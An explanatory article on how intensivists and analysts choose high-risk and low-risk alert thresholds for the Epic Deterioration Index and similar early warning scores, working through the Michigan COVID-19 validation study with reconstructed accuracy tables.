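# How clinicians set AI alert thresholds for ICU-level care and lower-acuity triage

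## Deterioration scores, cut-offs and the plots used to choose them

Clinicians assign every inpatient a level of care and revise it as the patient's condition changes. A patient who is getting worse on an ordinary ward may need an assessment for ICU-level care, meaning treatment or monitoring that normally only an intensive care unit (ICU) provides, even if the patient's bed is elsewhere. A patient who is doing well may be able to move to lower-acuity care, a setting with less monitoring and staffing, such as a field hospital, a general ward after the ICU, or home. Patients can be harmed if clinicians recognize deterioration late or move them to lower-acuity care too early. Hospitals don't have enough beds and staff to keep everyone at a higher level of care as a precaution.

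Many hospitals now support these decisions with a deterioration score, a number that ranks patients by their risk of becoming critically ill or dying and is recalculated during the stay. To act on the score, someone has to pick a cut-off, the value at which a patient counts as high-risk or low-risk. A cut-off that triggers a notification when crossed is an alert threshold.

In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) tested one such score at the University of Michigan on patients admitted with COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. The team, which included two intensivists (physicians who specialise in intensive care), used threshold-performance plots to choose one high-risk and one low-risk cut-off. These plots show four measures of accuracy at every possible cut-off.

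### What goes into a deterioration score

*Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) dates the first early warning score to 1997. These scores combine vital signs, and sometimes laboratory results or a nurse's worry, into a whole number. A higher number means deterioration is more likely, but it is not a probability. The two most common scores in the studies Fang and colleagues reviewed were the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS).

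The Michigan study used the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), a proprietary model built into Epic Systems' electronic health record. Epic held 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). The EDI runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes from admission to discharge. Epic developed it on data from three healthcare organisations from 2012 to 2016. It is meant to predict whether a patient will die or need resuscitation, ICU-level care or a rapid response team in the next 12 to 38 hours. Rapid response teams are staff, often from intensive care, who assess deteriorating patients on ordinary wards.

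Singh and colleagues list its inputs:

- age;
- systolic blood pressure, temperature, pulse, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation;
- nurses' assessments, namely the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness), a neurological assessment, heart rhythm and oxygen requirement;
- blood results, namely haematocrit, white cell count, platelet count, potassium, sodium, pH and urea nitrogen.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, by Gallo, Shieh and colleagues at Stanford (2024), describes the EDI as an ordinal logistic regression on 31 clinical measures. This type of model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a prediction about ordered categories of outcome. Epic has not published the weights, so outsiders cannot check the formula and have to compare the scores it produced with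 what happened to the patients.

The EDI uses only the latest value of each input, so a single abnormal reading can change the score even after a run of normal ones. Singh and colleagues found that the score changed substantially from one 15-minute calculation to the next, which means a patient can be above a cut-off at 10:00 and below it at 10:15.

### Measures of accuracy

Take 200 invented hospital stays. A cut-off flags 30 of the patients, and 20 of the 200 go on to deteriorate.

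| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who were flagged, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients who were not flagged, 162 of 180, or 90%. Both measures group patients by outcome, which clinicians at the bedside don't yet know.

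The predictive values instead group patients by whether they were flagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (12 of 30, or 40%). Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it (162 of 170, or 95%). That 95% is less impressive than it looks, because 90% of patients in this group never deteriorate. A hospital that called everyone low-risk, without using a score, would have an NPV of 90%.

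The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV, here 2.5, so clinicians would assess five flagged patients to find two who deteriorate. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, describe it as the number of false alerts for each true one. This is slightly wrong because the number also includes the true alert, so a value of 2.5 means 1.5 false alerts for each true one.

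PPV also depends on how common the outcome is, as Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, stress. The relation is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

With the table's sensitivity of 60%, specificity of 90% and prevalence of 10%, the formula gives a PPV of 40%. If only 2% of patients deteriorate, the PPV falls to 11% and the number needed to evaluate rises to about nine, even though the score separates the two groups just as well. When prevalence is this low, a small drop in specificity greatly reduces the PPV. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the example of a score with 99% sensitivity at a prevalence of 2%, where a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% halves the PPV, from about 66% to 33%.

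### Building the plot from ten patients

The two-by-two table describes one cut-off, while a threshold-performance plot repeats the arithmetic for every cut-off. For example, we can rank ten more invented patients from highest to lowest by the peak score each reached before deteriorating or going home. Four of the ten deteriorated. A patient is flagged if their peak score is at or above the cut-off.

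| Cut-off | Did the patient with this score deteriorate? | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | Yes | 1 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 72 | Yes | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 66 | No | 3 | 50% | 83% | 67% | 71% |
| 60 | Yes | 4 | 75% | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| 55 | No | 5 | 75% | 67% | 60% | 80% |
| 49 | No | 6 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 44 | Yes | 7 | 100% | 50% | 57% | 100% |
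| 36 | No | 8 | 100% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 31 | No | 9 | 100% | 17% | 44% | 100% |
| 22 | No | 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% | none |

At a cut-off of 81, the only flagged patient deteriorated, so the PPV is 100%, but three others deteriorated without being flagged. Lowering the cut-off to 72 adds a second patient who deteriorated, which doubles sensitivity. Lowering it to 66 adds a patient who stayed well, so specificity and PPV fall while sensitivity stays the same. Each further row adds one more flagged patient until, at 22, everyone is flagged and the NPV can't be calculated because no unflagged patients remain.

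The plot shows the cut-off on the horizontal axis and the percentages on the vertical axis, with a line joining the points for each measure. As the cut-off falls, sensitivity never falls and specificity never rises, but PPV and NPV can move either way. Here PPV falls from 100% to 67% and then rises to 75% in two steps, because one patient changes the percentage a lot when only three or four are flagged.

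To choose a high-risk cut-off, someone reads the right-hand side of the plot, where PPV is high, and checks how much sensitivity is left. In the example, both patients flagged at a cut-off of 72 deteriorated, but half the deteriorating patients go unflagged. A low-risk cut-off is chosen from the left-hand side, where NPV is high. Nobody below 44 deteriorated, but that is only three patients. Of the five patients from 44 to 66, two deteriorated. This 40% rate is the same as in the whole group of ten, so for half the group the score adds nothing to what the clinician already knew. Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the middle of the EDI's range, where most of their patients were.

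ML4LHS's *threshperf* (2023), a function for the statistical language R, does the same job on real data. It calculates the four measures at every score that occurs in the data unless the user names particular cut-offs. ML4LHS's *threshperf_plot* (2023) draws the curves together with a small plot of the distribution of scores. It can also display how many patients each PPV and NPV is based on, so users can see when a value of 100% comes from only two people. Both functions belong to ML4LHS's *runway*, the package that Singh and colleagues cite. Its home page carries a warning that the package is currently broken, but the arithmetic is simple enough for a hospital analyst to rewrite.

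### Predictions, patient-days and hospital stays

The ten-patient table has one row per patient. The EDI produces 96 scores a day, and an analyst could give each score its own row, group the scores by day, or use one row for the whole stay. These choices produce different plots from the same patients and scores.

A hypothetical patient moves to the ICU at the end of their fourth day in hospital. Their score exceeds the cut-off of 60 for five readings on day two, falls back below it, and exceeds it again for the last 20 readings before the transfer. An alert counts as correct if the transfer follows within 24 hours, whether alerts are counted by prediction or by day.

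| Counting unit | Rows | True positives | False positives | Missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 384 | 20 | 5 | 76 | 21% | 80% |
| Patient-day | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Hospital stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Under the third method, a patient counts as flagged if the score crosses the cut-off at any time before the outcome. The brief rise on day two is therefore a correct early alert under this method, but a false alarm under the first two.

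Cummings and colleagues, also at Michigan, counted the same stays both by prediction and by stay, so their figures isolate the effect of the counting method. Among 21,740 stays of patients without COVID-19, 4.21% included an adverse event, but an event followed within 24 hours of only 0.77% of predictions. For 607 COVID-19 stays, the figures were 20.6% and 3.20%. The EDI's average PPV across all levels of sensitivity (the area under the precision-recall curve) was also lower when counted by prediction. It was 0.274 by stay and 0.081 by prediction in patients without COVID-19, and 0.510 and 0.131 in those with it. Readers who saw 0.274 and 0.081 in separate papers could easily think they came from a good model and a bad one.

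It would be convenient if counting by stay always flattered a score, since readers could then correct for it. It doesn't. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, examined more than 5 million EDI predictions for 13,737 patients and found acceptable discrimination by prediction but poor discrimination by stay. (Discrimination is a score's ability to rank patients who deteriorate above those who don't.)

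Studies use different units of analysis. Of the 48 validation studies that Fang and colleagues reviewed, 34 counted hospital stays, 12 counted sets of observations and two did both. Of the studies that counted stays, half used a single score, mostly the first one recorded, and half used several, usually reduced to their maximum. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* uses an intermediate unit, the four-hour interval, and takes the highest EDI in each.

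Whether to count by stay, patient-day or prediction depends on what clinicians will receive. Singh and colleagues counted by stay because crossing the threshold once would be enough to alert a clinician to the patient. They also thought that the EDI fluctuated too much for individual readings to be a good guide. If an alert can fire again each morning, counting by patient-day better reflects the work it creates. Romero-Brufau and colleagues express workload this way, as alerts per day per 100 inpatients. Counting by prediction suits a score displayed on a screen that someone may glance at any time.

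Counting by stay makes longer stays more likely to be flagged, because a patient who stays for ten days has 960 chances to cross the cut-off, while a patient who stays for one day has 96. It also treats a crossing on day two as correct even if the patient collapses on day nine for an unrelated reason.

### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a patient first crossing the cut-off and the outcome. It exists only for flagged patients who deteriorate, and it limits what a clinician can do with the alert. A threshold-performance plot does not show lead time. Two cut-offs could have the same sensitivity and PPV even if one gives a day's notice and the other gives ten minutes.

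At an EDI cut-off of 64.8, Cummings and colleagues found a median lead time of about 32 hours in the COVID-19 stays, but lead times varied widely. A quarter of these patients reached the cut-off less than 5 hours before the event, and another quarter reached it 66 hours or more before. In that earliest quarter, the score may not have picked up the start of that deterioration.

Cummings and colleagues also tested lead time without fixing a cut-off, by deleting the scores from the last hours before each event and measuring accuracy on the rest. In patients without COVID-19, the EDI's average PPV, calculated by stay, fell from 0.274 with half an hour removed to 0.144 with 24 hours removed. Part of the fall occurs because patients who deteriorated within a day of admission drop out of the calculation, which lowers the prevalence. Still, an accuracy figure that includes the final hour before a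 transfer partly reflects patients whose deterioration nurses may already have noticed.

### What ROC curves and calibration plots add

Most published evaluations lead with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity as the cut-off moves. The area under the curve, called the AUROC or C-statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. In the ten-patient example, the deteriorating patient has the higher score in 20 of the 24 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with the 0.5 expected from random scores.

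The AUROC summarizes in one number how well a score ranks patients, which a threshold-performance plot cannot do, and it allows comparison between scores on different scales. But the axes of an ROC curve do not show cut-off values, and the curve does not account for prevalence. Patel and colleagues pooled seven validation studies of the EDI, covering 542,983 hospital encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.79. The cut-offs they collected from those studies ranged from 41 to 69, and the pooled AUROC does not help a hospital choose among them.

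The score with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compared two hypothetical scores, one with an AUROC of 0.93 and the other with 0.88. At a sensitivity of 85%, the first had a PPV of only about 11% and produced 16 calls a day for every 100 inpatients. At a sensitivity of 70%, the second had a PPV of 30% and produced six calls a day by their count, though their own prevalence and PPV give a figure closer to five. A rapid response team might well prefer the second score, which detects somewhat fewer of the deteriorating patients but produces less than half as many calls.

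A calibration plot groups patients by score and compares the predicted risk in each group with the share who had the outcome. Singh and colleagues did this by tenths of the EDI's distribution and found that the score overpredicts when read as a probability, so an EDI of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of deterioration. A poorly calibrated score can still support a workable cut-off, because recalibrating would relabel the horizontal axis of the threshold-performance plot without changing the curves' heights, provided that the new labels kept patients in the same order.

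A calibration plot also shows the risk near a particular score, whereas PPV and NPV average over everyone on one side of the cut-off. In the ten-patient example, the PPV at a cut-off of 60 is 75%, but that figure pools everyone from 60 to 81, and the risk for a patient who scores exactly 60 is probably lower. Similarly, the NPV at a cut-off of 55 is 80%, but that figure includes the patients at 22 and 31, so it probably overstates how safe a patient at 49 is. The plot does not show how many patients a cut-off would flag or leave out.

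### APPROVE: plotting the burden against sensitivity

In *Multicenter derivation and validation of an early warning score*, Dziadzko, Novotny and colleagues (2018) built APPROVE (Accurate Prediction of Prolonged Ventilation), a score from 0 to 1 that predicts death in hospital or at least 48 hours on a mechanical ventilator. They left ICU admission out of the outcome because hospitals differ so much in whom they admit that a score trained on admissions at one hospital may behave differently at another. The EDI's target and the Michigan study's outcome both include ICU-level care.

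The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Dziadzko and colleagues developed it on half of 68,775 admissions to four hospitals in 2013 and tested it on the other half, then ran it live on 2,258 admissions to a fifth hospital in 2017. For each stay, they found the first moment, if any, when the score exceeded a cut-off and checked whether the event occurred at any time afterwards.

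Dziadzko and colleagues put sensitivity on the horizontal axis of their charts. One set plots PPV against it, and the other plots the number of patients clinicians must evaluate to find one event. Neither axis uses a score's own scale, so APPROVE, MEWS and NEWS fit on the same charts and readers can compare them at the same sensitivity. The charts don't show the cut-off values, which the paper lists in a table. Some of its rows follow, with the number needed to evaluate calculated from the rounded PPV.

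| Score and cut-off | Year | Sensitivity | PPV | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVE above 0.15 | 2013 | 75% | 13% | 7.7 |
| APPROVE above 0.20 | 2013 | 69% | 17% | 5.9 |
| APPROVE above 0.25 | 2013 | 63% | 21% | 4.8 |
| MEWS above 4 | 2013 | 16% | 19% | 5.3 |
| NEWS above 6 | 2013 | 16% | 22% | 4.5 |
| APPROVE above 0.25 | 2017 | 64% | 16% | 6.3 |
| MEWS above 4 | 2017 | 67% | 7% | 14 |
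| NEWS above 4 | 2017 | 67% | 4% | 25 |

In 2013, a MEWS above 4 or a NEWS above 6 required about as many assessments per event as an APPROVE score above 0.25, but detected a quarter as many events. In 2017, the three scores' AUROCs did not differ significantly (0.90 for APPROVE, 0.79 for MEWS and 0.77 for NEWS), but at nearly equal sensitivity, clinicians would have had to assess about four times as many patients per event with NEWS as with APPROVE.

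A lower cut-off also gave earlier warning but more false alerts. In 2013, the median time from first crossing to event was 26.8 hours at a cut-off of 0.25 and 37.2 hours at 0.15. For intubation alone, the medians were shorter, between 9.4 and 12.6 hours.

There are two reasons to discount the 2017 figures. Clinicians at the fifth hospital received alerts for scores above 0.25, which may have changed their decisions about whom to intubate, and intubation was part of the outcome. Also, the software calculated the score only every four hours after admission, and 33 patients died or went onto a ventilator before they had a score. Dziadzko and colleagues reasonably excluded these patients, since no score was available to help them. But they made up about half of all patients with an event, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 64% to around a third.

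### Sampling error, the response to an alert, and the cost of mistakes

A curve based on forty events looks as reliable as one based on four thousand. APPROVE's sensitivity at 0.25 was almost the same in both years, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 60% to 66% in 2013, with more than a thousand events, and from 46% to 79% in 2017, with about 35. Estimates are least certain at the ends of a threshold-performance plot, where high-risk and low-risk cut-offs usually fall. In the ten-patient example, the PPV of 100% at a cut-off of 72 comes from two patients. Wilson's method, which ML4LHS's plotting function uses for its intervals, puts the lower limit at 34%. If the same PPV came from twenty patients, the lower limit would be 84%. Analysts who choose the best-looking point on the curve run a further risk, because that point may be high partly by chance.

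The plot also doesn't show what happens after the alert. At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues studied an alert that fired when the EDI reached 65. It prompted the patient's nurse and physician to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but required no particular treatment. A PPV of 40% would be acceptable for such a conversation, but much less so if every alert took up an ICU bed. Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept a PPV below 50% for early warning scores because the response is a brief assessment and the event may be fatal. Dziadzko and colleagues suggest tailoring the cut-off to the risk of the intervention and to an acceptable rate of alerts, which a team can set in advance as an alert budget.

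The curves also don't show how much worse one mistake is than another. A point of sensitivity and a point of specificity take up the same height on the plot, but an unflagged patient may have a cardiac arrest, while a false alert may take ten minutes of a nurse's time. The harms change again for a move to lower-acuity care, because a patient wrongly called low-risk deteriorates where fewer people are watching. Two intensivists could agree on the curves and still choose different cut-offs because they disagree about the harm ratio, which is how bad an unnecessary action is compared with the benefit of a needed one.

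## The Michigan study: two intensivists choose two cut-offs

In the spring of 2020, many American hospitals were using the EDI to help manage COVID-19 patients, although nobody had published a peer-reviewed test of it. *Validating a Widely Implemented Deterioration Index Model Among Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2020) gave the first independent results. It appeared on 29 April as a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) covering 174 patients. A second version, posted on 20 June, covered 392 hospital stays, and the *Annals of the American Thoracic Society* published the study in July 2021. Between the first preprint and the journal article, the high-risk cut-off rose from 64.8 to 68.8, while the low-risk cut-off stayed at 37.9. The figures below come from the journal article unless otherwise noted.

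### Patients, exclusions and outcome

Singh and colleagues studied adults with COVID-19 who were admitted to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system in Ann Arbor, between 9 March and 20 May 2020. The study covered 392 stays by 369 people, 19 of whom were admitted twice and two three times. The median age was 64, and 43% of the stays were by women and 43% by Black patients.

The team left out four groups:

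- 215 stays that began in an ICU;
- 34 that ended with discharge to hospice care;
- 10 without any EDI scores;
- 27 patients who were still in hospital and had not yet had the outcome.

Patients who moved to comfort care within the hospital stayed in the study. Leaving out direct ICU admissions makes sense because clinicians don't need a warning about patients already in intensive care. The last exclusion makes deterioration look slightly more common than it was, because it removes only patients who had so far stayed well. If none of the 27 went on to deteriorate, the true share would be 25%, not the reported 26%. This exclusion made a much bigger difference in the preprint.

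The outcome was the first occurrence of ICU-level care, mechanical ventilation or death at any point in the hospital stay. It occurred in 103 stays, at a median of 2.5 days after admission. Of these stays, 88 (85%) included ICU-level care, 44 included ventilation and 35 ended in death, with many patients having more than one of these events. The study therefore largely measures how well the EDI predicted Michigan clinicians' decisions about who should receive ICU-level care. Those decisions reflect how ill a patient is, but they can also reflect local habits and how many beds are free.

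Michigan Medicine had calculated the EDI for every inpatient since late 2018 as part of an evaluation. Singh and colleagues state that no clinical protocol used the score during this time and that clinicians were therefore blind to it. Clinicians who see a score can change the outcome it is meant to predict. If doctors had moved patients to the ICU because of a high EDI, the score would have looked more accurate than it was. If they had used it to treat patients early and prevent a collapse, some correct warnings would have counted as false alarms.

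The blinding may not have been complete. *Hospitals tap Epic AI tool to identify COVID-19 patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relayed a report by the health news outlet STAT that named the University of Michigan among dozens of hospitals using the EDI to gauge COVID-19 patients' risk. The journal article deserves more weight because it is the first-hand source, but the two accounts could both be true if staff were looking at the score without building it into a protocol. In that case, a few clinicians may have seen it.

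### Choosing from the plots

Singh and colleagues drew two threshold-performance plots. For the high-risk plot, they took each patient's highest EDI during the stay, ignoring any scores after the outcome. For the low-risk plot, they took the highest EDI in the first 48 hours and included only the 286 patients who were still in hospital at 48 hours and had not had the outcome. They chose 48 hours because a decision to move patients by then could help a hospital during a surge. Each plot also had a histogram of these peak scores.

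The team then picked the two cut-offs "in consultation with intensivists on our research team". The intensivists were Thomas Valley and Michael Sjoding, both co-authors. The high-risk cut-off was meant to find patients who would probably need ICU-level care, and the low-risk cut-off to find patients who might be suitable for lower-acuity care.

Singh and colleagues do not report the intensivists' criteria for choosing the cut-offs, or whether the two had a target PPV or a minimum sensitivity in mind. They also don't say whether Valley and Sjoding read the plots separately, whether they disagreed, or how they would have settled a disagreement. Intensivists at another hospital could therefore copy the two numbers but could not repeat the procedure. Readers also cannot tell how far apart two other intensivists' choices would have been with the same plots.

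The results partly explain the choice of the high-risk cut-off. Singh and colleagues found no cut-off with both a high PPV and a high sensitivity, and at 68.8 they accepted a low sensitivity in return for a high PPV. That fits their stated purpose, because a patient with a 74% chance of the outcome is likely to need ICU-level care. A hospital that only wanted a nurse to take a second look could reasonably have chosen a lower cut-off. Calculating net benefit would have made the preference for PPV over sensitivity explicit.

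In an accompanying editorial, *A Bold First Toe into the Uncharted Waters*, Weissman (2021) praised the team for tying cut-offs to bedside decisions, which many evaluations of prediction models fail to do. He is right that this improves on reporting an AUROC alone, but knowing which decision a cut-off is for does not explain why 68.8 is better for it than 65 or 72.

### The high-risk cut-off of 68.8

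At a cut-off of 68.8, the EDI flagged 14% of stays, with a PPV of 74% and a sensitivity of 39%. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* reports these results as percentages, which are precise enough to recover the patient counts. A sensitivity of 39% among 103 patients means 40 true positives, because 39 would give 38% and 41 would give 40%. With 40 true positives, only a total of 54 flagged patients gives a PPV that rounds to 74%. Subtraction gives the rest of the table.

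| Reconstructed from the reported percentages | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDI reached 68.8 | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| EDI stayed below 68.8 | 63 | 275 | 338 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

The 54 flagged stays are 13.8% of 392, and 54 divided by 40 is 1.35, which rounds to the reported number needed to evaluate of 1.4. The calculated specificity is 95% and the calculated NPV is 81%.

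Patients the score flagged were almost three times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient in the study. But the flagged group was small, and 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated had not reached the cut-off beforehand. Of the patients the score did not flag, 19% deteriorated, so a ward could not assume that a patient without an alert was safe.

The PPV of 74% (40 out of 54) is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 84% by Wilson's method. For the sensitivity (40 out of 103), the interval is 30% to 48%. Both intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the calculation treats repeat stays by the same person as independent and doesn't account for the team having chosen the cut-off using data from the same patients.

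The median lead time was 24 hours, with an interquartile range of 1.4 to 83 hours. Of the 40 true positives, about ten therefore crossed the cut-off less than an hour and a half before the outcome, and about 20 crossed it at least a day before. An alert at 68.8 would have given a full day's notice for about one in five of the 103 patients who deteriorated. About ten patients crossed the cut-off more than 83 hours ahead, well beyond the 12 to 38 hours for which Epic designed the score.

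These alerts are hypothetical, since Michigan sent none to clinicians during the study. Weissman points out that counting by stay probably makes the EDI look better than it would in use. Singh and colleagues also analysed each prediction separately, counting an outcome only if it followed within 4, 8, 12 or 24 hours. Weissman notes that the PPVs in that analysis ranged from 5.5% to 24%. If staff responded separately to every such reading, they would make about four to 18 assessments for each correct one, compared with 1.4 when counting by stay.

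The stay-level figure still suits an alert that fires once per patient, but the 74% refers to the whole remaining stay. A doctor who receives the alert at 3 a.m. cannot conclude that the patient has a 74% chance of needing intensive care by the next evening.

Other deterioration scores seem to share the EDI's modest sensitivity. The EDI's AUROC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84) is close to the 0.76 to 0.82 that Singh and colleagues cite for three other scores in patients without COVID-19. They also mention a COVID-19 model with a reported AUROC of 0.95, but its developers built and tested it on 133 patients with 75 predictors. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model partly fitted chance patterns in its small sample.

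### The low-risk cut-off of 37.9

The low-risk analysis applied only to patients who got through the first two days. By then, 48 of the 103 patients who deteriorated during the study had done so. Of the 286 patients who remained, 55 (19%) deteriorated later. The EDI ranked this group less well, with an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.73), unsurprisingly, since the easiest patients to classify had already gone home or to intensive care.

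Singh and colleagues report that patients who never exceeded 37.9 in the first 48 hours had a 90% chance of avoiding the outcome for the rest of their stay. The sensitivity was 91%, meaning that 91% of the patients who later deteriorated had exceeded the cut-off and so were not labelled low-risk.

Without the score, these patients have an estimated 19% risk of the outcome, and the low-risk label lowers that to 10%. If a hospital moved ten patients with the low-risk label to a field hospital, it could expect one to deteriorate, compared with about two if it chose the ten at random. Nearly halving the risk is useful when beds are short, but one in ten is a lot of patients to have deteriorating in a place with fewer staff. Singh and colleagues say that clinicians should not step down a patient's care based on the EDI alone.

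The number of patients who received the label is unclear. It is given as "14 (13%)" in both the abstract and the results section, but 14 is 5% of 286, and 13% of 286 is 37. A count of 14 also conflicts with the other results. A sensitivity of 91% means that five of the 55 patients who deteriorated had the low-risk label. If only 14 patients had the label, the NPV would be 64%, not 90%.

The figure is most likely left over from the first preprint, where the low-risk analysis covered 109 patients, of whom 14 (13%) stayed below 37.9. The reported NPV was 93%, which fits 13 of 14. Singh and colleagues also write that they excluded 65 patients who had gone home or deteriorated within 48 hours, a number that seems to come from the same preprint. It was correct there, where 174 minus 109 is 65, but in the larger study 392 minus 286 is 106. The second preprint had already reported "14 (13%)" alongside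 the 286 patients, so the mistake was not corrected during peer review. As of March 2026, PubMed listed no erratum for the article.

If the sensitivity and NPV are right, between 48 and 52 of the 286 patients (17% to 18%) had the low-risk label. The following table is a reconstruction that uses 50, and Singh and colleagues have not confirmed its counts.

| Reconstructed, assuming 50 low-risk patients | Deteriorated after 48 hours | Did not deteriorate | Total |
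|---|---|---|---|
| Highest EDI in first 48 hours below 37.9 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Highest EDI in first 48 hours 37.9 or above | 50 | 186 | 236 |
| Total | 55 | 231 | 286 |

On these counts, the label covers about one patient in six rather than one in twenty, so it would free more beds than the printed figure suggests. It would still miss most of the patients who could safely have moved, since only about 45 of the 231 who stayed well had the label.

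The risk estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five patients out of 50, which gives a Wilson interval of 4% to 21%. At 4%, the label would identify patients who could probably move with modest precautions, but at 21% those patients would be no safer than the average patient in the group. The AUROC's interval excludes 0.5, so the EDI carries some information about who will deteriorate after 48 hours, but the study is too small to show how safe the patients below 37.9 are.

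### Why the high-risk cut-off moved from 64.8 to 68.8

The two versions of the study show how more data can affect a cut-off. The same team used the same score at the same hospital, and the second period of admissions contains the first, so the two sets of patients overlap. The counts of flagged patients, the specificities and the intervals in this table were reconstructed from the reported percentages.

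| | Preprint, April 2020 | Journal article, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions from 9 March until | 7 April | 20 May |
| Patients or stays analysed | 174 | 392 |
| Left out because still in hospital without the outcome | 78 | 27 |
| Deteriorated | 61 (35%) | 103 (26%) |
| High-risk cut-off | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| Flagged | 30 (17%) | 54 (14%) |
| PPV | 80% | 74% |
| 95% interval for the PPV | 63% to 90% | 61% to 84% |
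| Sensitivity | 39% | 39% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Median lead time | 28 hours | 24 hours |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns, but the EDI cut-off is four points higher in the second. Singh and colleagues do not explain the change. The intensivists may have wanted to keep the balance they had chosen the first time, or they may have judged the new plot independently and arrived at a similar balance, but we cannot tell which without written criteria.

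Chance could account for much of the move, because the numbers are so small that the position of the cut-off may depend on two or three patients. The preprint's PPV of 80% came from 24 true positives and six false positives, and two more false positives would have lowered it to 75%. The sensitivity of 39% was based on 61 patients who deteriorated, and its 95% interval runs from 28% to 52%.

The patients also changed. The median age rose from 61 to 64, and age is one of the EDI's inputs. The share with congestive heart failure rose from 11% to 21%. The median time from admission to the outcome rose from 1.3 to 2.5 days, so patients who deteriorated had more time to reach a high peak score beforehand. Any of these differences could raise peak scores, and a cut-off would then have to be higher to flag a similar share of each group.

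The simpler and more likely explanation for the fall in the PPV is that the preprint left out 78 patients who were still in hospital in April 2020 and had not had the outcome. Including them as patients who had not yet deteriorated would have reduced the share who deteriorated from 35% to 24%. Adding the 27 patients still in hospital in the journal article lowers its share only from 26% to 25%. So the two periods may have been much more alike than 35% and 26% suggest, with the preprint's figure inflated because patients who deteriorate quickly enter the data sooner than patients with long, uneventful stays. The lower share is enough to explain the fall in the PPV, since combining the preprint's sensitivity and specificity with the journal article's 26% gives a PPV of 73%, almost exactly what Singh and colleagues found.

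If a hospital sets its own cut-off in the middle of an outbreak, its first few weeks of data will contain too many patients who deteriorated early, and a PPV based on those data will be too high. Waiting until nearly everyone in the group has either left hospital or deteriorated would remove most of this bias, but would delay the choice of cut-off.

In both versions, the team chose the high-risk cut-off and measured its performance on the same patients, which tends to make a cut-off look better than it would in new patients. Singh and colleagues could have checked this by testing 64.8 only on patients who arrived after 7 April, none of whom had influenced the choice. Instead, they pooled the old and new patients and chose again. The published plot includes 64.8, but the article doesn't report its performance separately for the later patients. Cummings and colleagues also used a cut-off of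 64.8 when they measured lead times.

A team with only one set of patients could use bootstrapping to estimate how unstable its choice of cut-off is. Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the original patients, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeats the analysis on each sample. Singh and colleagues used 1,000 samples to obtain the interval for the AUROC. Doing the same for a cut-off would have required choosing a new one for each sample, which is too many plots for two intensivists to read. A computer could instead apply a written rule, such as "the lowest cut-off with a PPV of at least 70%", to every sample and show how widely the cut-offs vary. The intensivists could still set the rule and overrule its result.

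The low-risk cut-off is a partial exception. It stayed at 37.9 while the number of patients in the analysis grew from 109 to 286. If the team kept the earlier value, the new patients gave it something like an independent test. In that case, subtracting the preprint's 14 low-risk patients and one deterioration from the reconstructed table leaves about 36 new low-risk patients, of whom four (11%) deteriorated. That rate is a little higher than the preprint's 7% and close to the 10% for the whole group. Singh and colleagues do not say whether they kept 37.9 or chose it again, and the numbers are very small.

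The preprint also tested whether a rising score was a better warning than a high one, as some hospitals had suggested. The EDI's slope was less predictive than the score itself, with an AUROC of 0.68 over the previous four hours and 0.67 over the previous eight, compared with 0.76 for the score.

### One cut-off for different groups of patients

Singh and colleagues checked whether the EDI ranked patients equally well across age, sex and race groups, and found similar AUROCs. They caution that the intervals were wide and that they could not rule out bias against Black patients. The check was important because other researchers had found racial bias in widely used commercial models that did not include race as an input.

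A single cut-off can work better for some groups than others even when their AUROCs are similar. If one group's scores were all five points too high, the score could rank patients within that group perfectly and still flag too many of them at 68.8. A hospital would need to compare each group's PPV and sensitivity at the cut-off, and the Michigan data, with 40 true positives in total, could hardly support that comparison.

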